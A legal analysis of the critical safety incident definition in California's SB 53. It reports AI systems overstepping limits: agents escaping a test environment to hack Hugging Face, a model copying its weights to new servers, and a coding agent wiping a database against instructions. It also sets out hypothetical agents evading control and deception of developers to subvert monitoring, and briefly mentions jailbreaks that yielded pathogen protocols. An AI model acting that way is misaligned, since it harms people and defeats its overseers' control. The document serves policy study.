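# California SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident

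## What counts as a critical safety incident, and whose incidents count

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a California statute on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, a few months after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047. According to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed it 59 to 7, the Senate agreed to the final wording 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

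The act requires developers to publish basic information about their models, requires the biggest companies to publish their safety procedures as well, and protects employees who raise concerns. Developers must also report every "critical safety incident", usually within 15 days, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The act doesn't require them to report events that fall outside its definition of that phrase, however alarming. In July 2026, for example, AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's position was that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

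### The four limbs

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added the definition of a critical safety incident to the state's Business and Professions Code as section 22757.11(d). The definition has four numbered alternatives, which lawyers call limbs.

One part of the definition covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, tampering with them, and copying them out of the developer's systems ("exfiltration"), if death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without its developer.

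The catastrophic-harm category covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident and in one of three listed ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

The loss-of-control limb is the shortest, and covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

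One type of critical safety incident is a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if the way it happens demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

| Limb | Trigger | Harm required | Link to catastrophic risk |
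|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of model weights | Death or bodily injury | None |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm resulting from that risk | The harm must come from a catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | None |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None | The conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

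The list opens with the words "any of the following", so an event needs to meet only one of the four items. Three of them require that someone be hurt, or property damaged, before an event is reportable. The harm need not be large in every case. For example, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident if one person is injured as a result, but not if nobody is injured, even if the thief now holds a model that could help to build a weapon.

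The deception category is the only one of the four that does not require harm, and a reader who relies on summaries may never learn of it. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), a client note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, defines a critical safety incident using only the other three.

The part of SB 53 that amends the Labor Code contains a nearly identical definition, which helps identify the employees whom the whistleblower provisions protect, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code definition is broader in two ways. It applies to foundation models generally, without the computing threshold, and its clause on model weights covers incidents that cause property damage but no injury. This definition does not affect what a developer must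 report to Cal OES.

### Why the Legislature wanted the reports

Two of the act's opening findings deal with incident reporting. One is that reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence". The other is that timely reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", so that the government can respond if models develop capabilities that threaten the public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes a more ambitious aim, which is that the mechanism should help people identify and mitigate potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes.

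More broadly, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the act as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early or leave society exposed if they wait. Disclosure by the companies, which hold most of the technical knowledge, is supposed to supply the missing evidence.

The definition only partly serves these aims. If the state learns of a stolen model only after someone has been hurt, it learns of an ongoing risk but hardly of an emerging one. The committee's analysis lists this among the changes made to address opposition to the bill: certain categories of incident were narrowed to those that actually result in harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called the result "a high bar". They expected it to lighten the burden on companies, but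 thought it might leave the government less able to address future harms.

The purpose still has some legal weight because the act must be construed liberally to carry out its purposes. That rule may help where a word's meaning is doubtful, but it could hardly justify ignoring "death or bodily injury" in the parts of the definition that contain those words.

### What the Office of Emergency Services does

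Cal OES had to create a channel for reports, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file them confidentially. A report must include the date of the incident, a short description, whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, so whoever files the report has to apply the definition first. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

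Cal OES and the Attorney General may share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot obtain them through a records request, and even lawmakers' copies may have redactions to protect what companies regard as trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

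The agency cannot rewrite the definition. Its only rulemaking power under the act is to designate federal rules with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which a developer may then follow instead of California's. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That list omits "critical safety incident", so the act has no routine process for revisiting that term's definition. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California unveiled wide-ranging recommendations for AI safety legislation on 18 November 2026, but recommendations do not change what a developer has to report.

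### Which models count

An event counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves a frontier model. The parts of the definition covering model weights, loss of control and deception each use the term "frontier model", and the part covering catastrophic harm relies on the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the term.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A program that can only read X-rays would not qualify, no matter how much computing went into it. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The threshold applies to the total number of operations in training, not the speed of the computers.

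The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, typically on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications that the developer applies. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run, 0.5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.15 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model even though the original run alone was below the threshold. A model can therefore become a frontier model months after its release, through additional training.

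Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though they expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, yet tests by the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation had indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated that, as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing power than it does today. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations are meant to address this, but only the Legislature can change the threshold.

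The act encourages but does not require reports for models below the threshold. The Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Which developers must report

A frontier developer is a person, in practice nearly always a company, who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. This second condition seems to matter for companies that build on other people's models. A start-up that downloads a finished frontier model and fine-tunes it a little has itself used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so on the most natural reading it does not become a frontier developer.

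That definition does not depend on revenue. But a large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers must meet extra requirements, such as publishing a safety framework and regularly sending Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

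All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, whatever their size. Section 22757.13(c) begins "a frontier developer shall report any critical safety incident", with no mention of size. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the duty in those terms, and the Assembly committee's analysis refers to "any frontier model developer". Several summaries, including those by Davis Wright Tremaine and by Singer and Phillips-Robins, instead place the duty on large frontier developers, and the digest at the head of a bill analysis for the California Legislature also refers to "large" developers. The confusion may come from the penalty clause, which applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer must therefore report incidents but does not face the act's civil fine if it fails to do so.

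A developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" once it discovers them, including incidents that happen while a customer is running the model. It does not have to report incidents involving a competitor's model.

An incident can count even if the model is not on the market. The act defines "deploy" as, roughly, making a model available to others, and uses the term to set when developers must publish transparency reports. The word does not appear in the four limbs of the incident definition or in the reporting duty. Incident reports must also state whether the incident was associated with internal use, which would make little sense if internal incidents did not count. A finding cannot add a condition that the operative sections lack, even though the one about "post-deployment impacts" suggests a narrower concern.

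A model still in training, such as one undergoing reinforcement learning, is also plainly covered as a frontier model once it has passed 10^26 operations. Coverage is less clear early in a first training run, because the act describes a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount, and a half-trained model may not have reached it. The company is already a frontier developer at that point, because it has begun the training and intends to use the necessary computing power. That fact and the instruction to construe the act liberally favor treating the unfinished model as covered, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

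### The order of the questions

For any given event, the inquiry runs in this order:

1. Was the model involved a foundation model whose training, later modifications included, took more than 10^26 operations? If not, a report is voluntary.
2. Is the company a frontier developer, and is the model its own? If not, it has no duty to report, though anyone may still file a report as a member of the public.
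3. Did someone die or suffer bodily injury because of unauthorized access to the weights, tampering with them or their exfiltration, or because of a loss of control of the model?
4. Did harm result from a catastrophic risk that materialized?
5. Did the model deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk?

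An event is a critical safety incident, which the developer must report, if the answer is yes to both of the first two questions and to at least one of the last three.

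## The two limbs that require death or bodily injury

The weights limb and the loss-of-control limb both require death or bodily injury, and an injury to one person can be enough. The weights limb covers someone opening, altering or taking the model's files. The loss-of-control limb concerns what a model does while it is running, and it is much harder to apply because the Legislature never defined "loss of control".

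### Access, modification and exfiltration

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the copy of the act in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, begins the weights limb with "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights of a frontier model. Any one of these acts meets this part of the definition. An intruder who opens the weights and runs the model on the company's own servers has gained access to them, even if no copy leaves those servers. Someone who alters some of the weights so that the model gives dangerous answers on one subject has modified them without taking anything.

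The wording does not require the act to be carried out by a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a laboratory study in which researchers presented a model with code and weights as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when it had the opportunity. If a frontier model copied its real weights this way without its developer's permission, that would be exfiltration, and the limb would apply if the copying led to an injury.

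This limb applies only if someone opens, alters or copies the weights themselves. The National Law Review calls weights a model's "core programming", which could mislead, since weights are numbers, separate from the software that runs the model. A thief who takes only that software, the training data, or the hidden instructions that a company places ahead of each conversation has not accessed the weights. Neither has someone who logs in to a chatbot with a stolen password and sees only its answers.

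Distillation also falls outside the limb. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers to a large number of questions. The resulting model may behave much like the original, but the company never reads, changes or moves the original's weights, and its own model acquires new ones in training. Distillation is therefore outside the limb even if the company broke the rival's terms of use and the new model later injures somebody.

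### When access is unauthorized

"Unauthorized" has to apply to all three acts, since a developer's own engineers open, modify and copy weights as part of their jobs. SB 53 doesn't define the word. Under its ordinary meaning, the developer decides who may do what with its weights, and permission to do one thing doesn't include permission to do another. An employee who may inspect the weights at work but takes a copy home has exfiltrated them without authority. The Legislature clearly had insiders in mind when it required large developers, elsewhere in the bill, to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties".

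Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The act counts this as deploying the model, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to third parties for modification or copying. Anyone who downloads those weights therefore has the developer's permission, so the download is not unauthorized access, whatever that person later does with the model.

Retraining a downloaded model is harder to classify if the license forbids certain changes, such as removing safeguards. A user who makes a forbidden change has modified the weights without the developer's authorization, and the text does not rule out conditional permission. But under that reading, a stranger's breach of the license, on a computer the developer has never seen, would become the developer's critical safety incident whenever someone was hurt as a result. It is hard to tell whether the Legislature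 intended this.

This limb can still apply to an openly released model. The duty to describe security practices covers only *unreleased* weights, but the incident definition has no such restriction. If an attacker broke into a site that hosts a published model and replaced the file with an altered one, that would be an unauthorized modification, even though anyone was free to download the original. If the altered version resulted in an injury, the modification would count as a critical safety incident.

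It is also unclear whether the limb covers accidental leaks. The vetoed SB 1047, as AGORA reproduces it, listed "inadvertent release" and "escape" of the weights alongside theft, but SB 53 uses neither term. If an employee uploads a model to a public page by mistake, nobody has set out to defeat the company's security, but the employee had no authority to publish the file and the strangers who find it have no authority to take it. The better view is that such a leak can meet the limb if an injury follows.

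### One injured person is enough

Neither the act nor Cal OES's reporting page explains what "bodily injury" means, so the best guide is the wording elsewhere in the same chapter. The definition of catastrophic risk requires death of, or "serious injury" to, more than 50 people, and the rule on urgent disclosure uses "serious physical injury". The weights and loss-of-control limbs omit "serious" and set no minimum number of people. Courts generally presume that a legislature changes its wording deliberately, so one person's broken finger should be enough to meet the injury requirement.

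The ordinary meaning of "bodily" still excludes fright, humiliation or depression without any physical effect. Physical self-harm and poisoning would qualify as bodily injuries.

Financial loss never counts under these two limbs, however large. The Legislature included property damage in the weights clause of the whistleblower definition (reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*) but not in the version that governs reports, so a court would have little reason to read it into the latter. Secondary accounts can mislead on this point. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that a loss of control is reportable if it results in "injury or major property damage", but the clause on loss of control doesn't mention property in either version. The law firm Goodwin appears to quote the Labor Code's wording when describing what developers must report to Cal OES.

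According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the bill's last amendments added the injury requirement. Because of this requirement, a theft can become part of a critical safety incident long after it happens. If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's best model in March, and somebody's use of the copy causes a death in October, the theft becomes part of a critical safety incident only in October.

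The developer may never learn of this, because it has no record of how a thief uses the model on private machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a similar problem with openly released models, whose misuse is harder to trace because people can copy, modify and run them outside controlled environments.

### How close the causal link must be

The weights limb applies to an act that "results in" death or bodily injury, and the loss-of-control limb to a loss of control "causing" it. The two expressions don't obviously differ, and both seem to require causation in the ordinary legal sense, meaning that the harm would not have happened otherwise and the link is not too remote.

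The definition of catastrophic risk is looser, requiring only that a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. This difference suggests that, under these two limbs, the theft or loss of control must be more than a minor influence. It need not be the only cause, however. For example, if one driver was speeding and the other was looking at a phone, both may have caused the crash.

Whether the limb covers a theft of weights can depend on whether the injury would have happened anyway. If a criminal uses a stolen model to plan an attack when a free one would have worked just as well, the attack would probably have gone ahead without the theft, and the injury did not result from it. But a human decision between the theft and the injury cannot always break the causal link. A stolen copy hurts nobody until someone uses it, so if the thief's decision to use it excused the developer from reporting,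 the limb would hardly ever apply to stolen weights.

Under the loss-of-control limb, the loss of control, and not merely the model, must cause the injury. Suppose an operator can no longer supervise a model, but the model keeps following its original instructions correctly and someone is hurt. If the same injury would have happened under full supervision, the loss of control didn't cause it.

### What "loss of control" could mean

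Specialists don't agree on a definition either. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much existing work doesn't explain what control is. For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues looked for a usable definition in the AI literature and in fields such as aviation, defense and nuclear power, and didn't find one.

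The closest phrase in SB 53 is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. This suggests that a user's control matters as well as the developer's, so the National Law Review's paraphrase of the limb, "loss of developer control", is probably too narrow.

The phrase is less helpful in deciding what must happen for control to be lost. A model evades control by doing something, but people can also lose control of a model without the model evading it. If a software fault disconnects the operator's console, an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) may carry on with its task while nobody can reach it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues more generally that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it. The Legislature used active verbs elsewhere in the act, including "circumventing"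 for oversight and "subvert" for controls. It chose the neutral "loss of control" here, and the limb is best read as covering both evasion and accident.

Control also has to mean more than possession. A developer whose weights have been stolen has, in a sense, lost control of its model, but if that were enough, the weights limb would be largely redundant. A developer that gives its model away has also lost control in this sense. The loss-of-control limb makes more sense if it concerns people's ability to direct or stop what a running model does.

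The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which left Stix and colleagues unsure whether a costly but possible recovery would count. The new wording includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. The report still distinguishes such scenarios from the unintended behavior of present-day systems, and concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to bring them about.

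The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models has a much lower threshold. It refers to risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues tested the two definitions on a real event in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. They concluded that the event fits the Code's definition but not the Safety Report's, because the people involved had no difficulty regaining control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes more of the Code, including a list of possible sources of the risk, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to goal modification, so the drafters may have meant something more serious than a coding assistant ignoring instructions.

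A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues also quote, goes further still. It would count any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, deviates from its designers' rules or operates beyond its intended scope, among other things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) falls somewhere in between. It requires a model to depart so far from its authorized constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the undesired outcomes.

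The table applies these definitions to four events. The verdicts cover only whether each event involves loss of control. None of the events would be reportable under this limb unless it also caused an injury.

| Definition | Chatbot gives a reply its developer trained it to refuse | Coding agent wipes a database against instructions | Agent ignores a stop command for ten minutes | System keeps copying itself and nobody can shut it down |
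|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's phrase on evading control | Unlikely | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguable | Yes, according to Stix and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Unlikely | Arguable | Probably | Yes |

### Which reading fits the limb

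The Safety Report's strict definition is defensible. In its findings, the Legislature lists loss of control alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as a source of catastrophic risk. A press release on the California State Senate website quotes a passage from the state's expert working group that groups loss of control with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On this view, "loss of control" is a technical term for a disaster, and the Legislature adopted it with that meaning.

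But the limb applies when even one person suffers a bodily injury. It would be strange to set such a low harm condition for events so extreme that recovery is nearly impossible, especially as the catastrophic-harm limb already covers models that evade control and cause large-scale harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition because it confines the term to catastrophic and existential risks. That makes sense for planning emergency responses, but it is a reason against using the definition here.

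Stix and colleagues' classification points to the same mismatch. They divide events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt, using economic damage as a rough measure of both. They call events below about $1.4 billion in damage "Deviation" and reserve "loss of control" for the more serious categories. They would therefore class an incident in which an agent escapes its operator's control and breaks someone's arm as a Deviation, even though the SB 53 limb seems to describe this kind of event.

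Ordinary usage also favors a broader reading. A driver who skids on ice has lost control of the car even if the skid lasts two seconds. Stix and colleagues found that aviation bodies use "loss of control" for an aircraft's deviation from its intended flight path, and that the automotive sector uses it for a rotation that takes a car off the driver's intended path. Pilots and drivers often recover from these events.

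On the most natural reading, a loss of control occurs if the developer or user could not direct or stop the model's conduct when it mattered, even if they managed to soon afterwards. This reading is close to the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, and the requirement to construe the act liberally also supports it. A developer could still plausibly argue for the Safety Report's definition, and the Cal OES reporting page doesn't resolve the matter.

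### A chatbot and a user's death

Suppose a man in a mental health crisis talks for several weeks with a chatbot that runs on a frontier model. The developer trained the model to discourage self-harm and to refer such users to a helpline. Late in the conversation, the chatbot instead helps him plan his suicide, and he dies. The service runs normally throughout, and the developer could have changed the model or switched it off at any time.

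The argument for reporting starts from the fact that the model did what its developer had tried to prevent. If control includes the ability to direct a model reliably, as in the EU Code, the developer didn't have it in that conversation. *Signals in the Noise* even calls it "technically" a loss of control event when a chatbot circumvents a guardrail (a safeguard against forbidden outputs). The death of one person satisfies the harm condition. The Legislature also said it wanted incident reports so that the state could monitor the effects of AI after deployment, and leaving a death of this kind unreported would undermine that aim.

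The counterargument is that a product can fail without anyone losing control of it. The Safety Report treats unreliable outputs and loss of control as separate subjects. Inside Privacy's summary of it, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, lists misleading medical advice under "reliability challenges". The Safety Report also discusses an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail. It calls the chatbot misaligned, meaning that its behavior conflicted with people's intentions, but leaves open whether such behavior is an early sign of anything that could contribute to loss of control. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* paraphrases the limb as loss of control "of an agent", and "agent" poorly describes a program that only writes replies.

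If every harmful reply were a loss of control, the words "loss of control" would add nothing, and the limb would cover any injury that a frontier model causes. The Legislature could easily have written the limb that way. Counting only replies that break the developer's own rules, as supporters of reporting might propose, would reward companies for having fewer safeguards. A careful company that trained its chatbot to refuse would have to report a death caused by a harmful reply, while a careless one that never tried to would not, because its chatbot broke no rule.

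Causation is a separate obstacle. The limb requires that a loss of control cause the death, and while the replies may have contributed, the man's illness and his own decision were also involved. A report is still possible, because if the evidence showed that he would not have died without the chatbot's help, the replies could be a cause despite his illness.

The argument against reporting is stronger on these facts, mainly because the developer could intervene throughout. But if the developer had found the problem and installed a correction, and the model had still encouraged users to harm themselves while engineers struggled to stop it, the developer would have lost the ability to direct the model. If a user then died because of those replies, the developer should report the death.

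### Five cases

In a hypothetical case, an engineer who has permission to open a frontier model's weights copies them to a personal drive and sells them. Eight months later, the buyer uses the model to break into the controls of a water treatment plant, which he couldn't have done with any other model, and a technician suffers a chemical burn. This is a critical safety incident under the weights limb. Authorization is the deciding element, because the engineer had permission to open the weights but not to take them away.

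Suppose a start-up opens thousands of accounts under false names, collects a frontier model's answers and trains a cheaper model on them. A patient follows the cheaper model's advice on a drug dose and is hospitalized with organ damage. The frontier model's developer has nothing to report under the weights limb, because the start-up never gained access to the weights.

A frontier model directs the robots in a warehouse. A supervisor orders it to stop, but it keeps the robots moving for four minutes until staff cut the power, and one of the robots breaks a worker's finger. This is a critical safety incident under the loss-of-control limb if a brief loss of control counts, as it does on the reading favored here. It would not count under the Safety Report's definition, because the staff regained control quickly and easily.

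A hypothetical agent evades its developer for two days and transfers $90 million from strangers' accounts before engineers shut it down. Few people would deny that the developer lost control, but the event doesn't meet the loss-of-control limb, because that limb requires death or bodily injury and nobody was physically hurt. The same requirement is an obstacle to treating the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as reportable under this limb.

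In one hypothetical case, an AI agent that balances the load on a city's electricity network ignores an engineer's order to hand back control and cuts off one district for an hour. A man falls on his unlit stairs and breaks his hip. Whether this is a critical safety incident depends on causation. The man might have held the rail more firmly, but he wouldn't have fallen with the lights on, and falls are a predictable result of a blackout, so it probably is one. If he had instead tripped the next morning on his way to complain to the electricity company, the link would be too remote.

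## Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized

This part of the definition covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It can include events that the parts on model weights and loss of control do not, such as an attack with a chemical weapon that a model helped to make, or the destruction of property without any injury. Its meaning depends mostly on the definition of catastrophic risk in section 22757.11(c).

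### The risk and the developer's part in it

A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". The act defines neither word and sets no minimum probability. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a reasonable person's decisions.

A developer could try to justify not reporting a disaster by arguing that nobody could have anticipated it, so it never involved a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Yet the state has the most reason to want reports of unexpected disasters. The argument should rarely succeed, because the Legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns in its findings, and a company that has published its plans for assessing a danger would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

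The risk must also come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Storage would include keeping weights on a server where they might be stolen. Use includes the company's own work with a model it hasn't released. Because deployment is covered, the risk can also come from a customer's misuse of the model.

The developer's activity has to "materially contribute" to the harm, but it needn't be the only or main cause. For example, if a terrorist group has money, a laboratory and most of the necessary knowledge, a model that solves the one step that had defeated the group's chemists has materially contributed to the attack. Correcting the spelling in their notes would not be a material contribution. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) paraphrases the test as whether use of the model "could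 cause" the harm, which sounds stricter than the statute.

### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum slightly misstates these figures as "50 or more people" and "at least $1 billion". Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough.

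The thresholds for harm to people and for property damage are alternatives, and nothing in the definition allows a developer or a court to combine them. An event that kills 45 people and destroys $950 million in property meets neither threshold.

The act defines property as "tangible or intangible property", so software, data and money in bank accounts can count alongside buildings and machines. It is less clear whether lost revenue counts. If a cyberattack grounds an airline for a week, the airline loses substantial income, but its aircraft and data may be intact, and earning less than expected is not obviously a loss of property.

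Under section 22757.16, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to or loss of property. If an attack destroys $300 million of a company's equipment and the company's stock market value then falls by $4 billion, only the $300 million counts. The exclusion wouldn't apply if an AI agent stole the shares themselves, because their owner would have lost the property and not just some of its value.

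### The three kinds of conduct

The statute requires harm on this scale to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary incorrectly lists these kinds of conduct as alternatives to the casualty threshold, which would make any evasion of control a catastrophic risk, however trivial the possible consequences.

One kind of conduct is providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The act doesn't specify how good the assistance has to be. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the September staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, offers some guidance by comparing models with search engines. A search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine the information and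 guide the user in making one. The analysis also describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got past chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, identified four potential pandemic pathogens and obtained detailed protocols. A list of pathogens would hardly count as expert-level assistance, but the protocols might if they were accurate enough to work.

The same analysis mentions an AI system for designing drugs that researchers modified in 2022 to reward toxicity. It generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. But a program built only to design molecules is not a foundation model, so its output could not create a catastrophic risk under the act.

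If a model helps a man build a truck bomb that kills 80 people, the developer probably has nothing to report under this part of the definition. Conventional weapons like this bomb are not among the four listed types, and the man committed the murders himself.

The definition also covers a model that carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The list of crimes omits arson, for example, so if a model used a robot to burn down a refinery, the event would have to qualify another way, perhaps because the model had evaded control.

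Murder and theft depend partly on what the offender intended. Applying the test requires imagining a human who did what the model did, but the act alone doesn't establish what that human intended. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the bill, lists "no meaningful human oversight" among "vague performance standards". It objects that employees could rely on such phrases in whistleblower lawsuits, but the vagueness matters at least as much to a developer deciding whether to report a cyberattack.

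The remaining kind of conduct is evading the control of the developer or user, which does not have to involve a weapon or a crime. A model that escaped its operator's control and then wrecked a power grid by mistake would qualify if the damage was large enough.

### What the definition excludes

A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. For example, a model doesn't create a catastrophic risk by repeating a passage from a published chemistry textbook. A similar answer from a rival chatbot doesn't meet this exception, because the chatbot also runs on a foundation model.

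The difficult case is a model that collects facts from 40 public papers and turns them into instructions that no single paper contains. Although each fact is public, the instructions arguably are not public in "substantially similar form". The committee's comparison with search engines supports this view, because the committee treats the ability to synthesize information as the new danger. So does the state expert working group's advice, which the committee quotes, to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies.

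The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully use a frontier model in an operation that kills more than 50 people, the developer does not have to report the deaths under this category. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments.

The act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system uses a frontier model to write appointment reminders, and a fault in an unrelated part of the system shuts down the intensive care unit, killing patients. Those deaths wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk just because the system includes the model. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion seems meant mostly for reassurance.

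### Two readings of "materialization"

This limb of the definition covers harm that results when a *risk* materializes. It would be easier to apply if it covered "a catastrophe", because people speak of a risk materializing in two ways. A town's flood risk materializes when the river bursts its banks, even if only three houses flood. But if an insurer has estimated the risk that a flood will destroy more than 50 houses, that risk materializes only when the flood destroys the 51st.

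Under the threshold reading, the harm itself must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Under the wider reading, any harm qualifies if it comes from an event that carried a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a developer's activity will contribute to a specified result, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If an incident kills 12 people and injures no one else, that result has not occurred.

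The other limbs support the same reading. The loss-of-control limb requires death or bodily injury, but on the wider reading the catastrophic-harm limb would sometimes require a developer to report a model that evaded control and caused only financial loss. The Legislature seems to have decided against that. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for the hearing on 16 July shows that the loss-of-control limb then included damage to "rights in money or property", which the enacted limb omits. It would be surprising if the Legislature had removed financial loss from one limb and left it in the next, though the overlap would be only partial, since the wider reading still requires a risk of catastrophe.

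The word "harm" supports the wider reading because no number or adjective such as "catastrophic" qualifies it. On the threshold reading, more than 50 deaths *are* the materialization of the risk, so it is odd to speak of harm "resulting from" it. On the wider reading, the dangerous event occurs first and harm then results from it, so each part of the phrase has its own meaning.

The rest of the act also treats catastrophic risk as a hazard that exists before anyone gets hurt. Large developers must assess it, reduce it and decide whether a model's capabilities could "pose" it. The part of the definition that covers deception refers to "materially increased catastrophic risk" without requiring any harm. If a catastrophic risk is a hazard, one can fairly say it materializes when the model does the dangerous thing, however many victims there are. The wider reading would also give the state earlier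 warning, so the rule of liberal construction favors it.

The legislative record does not settle which reading is correct. In its September analysis, the committee describes catastrophic risks as "those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which fits either reading. Later it says that developers must immediately notify law enforcement of a critical incident, "such as the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". This example seems to support the wider reading, since a developer could detect such help long before 51 people fell ill. But it also covers a weapon that nobody has released, which has not yet caused any harm, and even the wider reading requires some harm.

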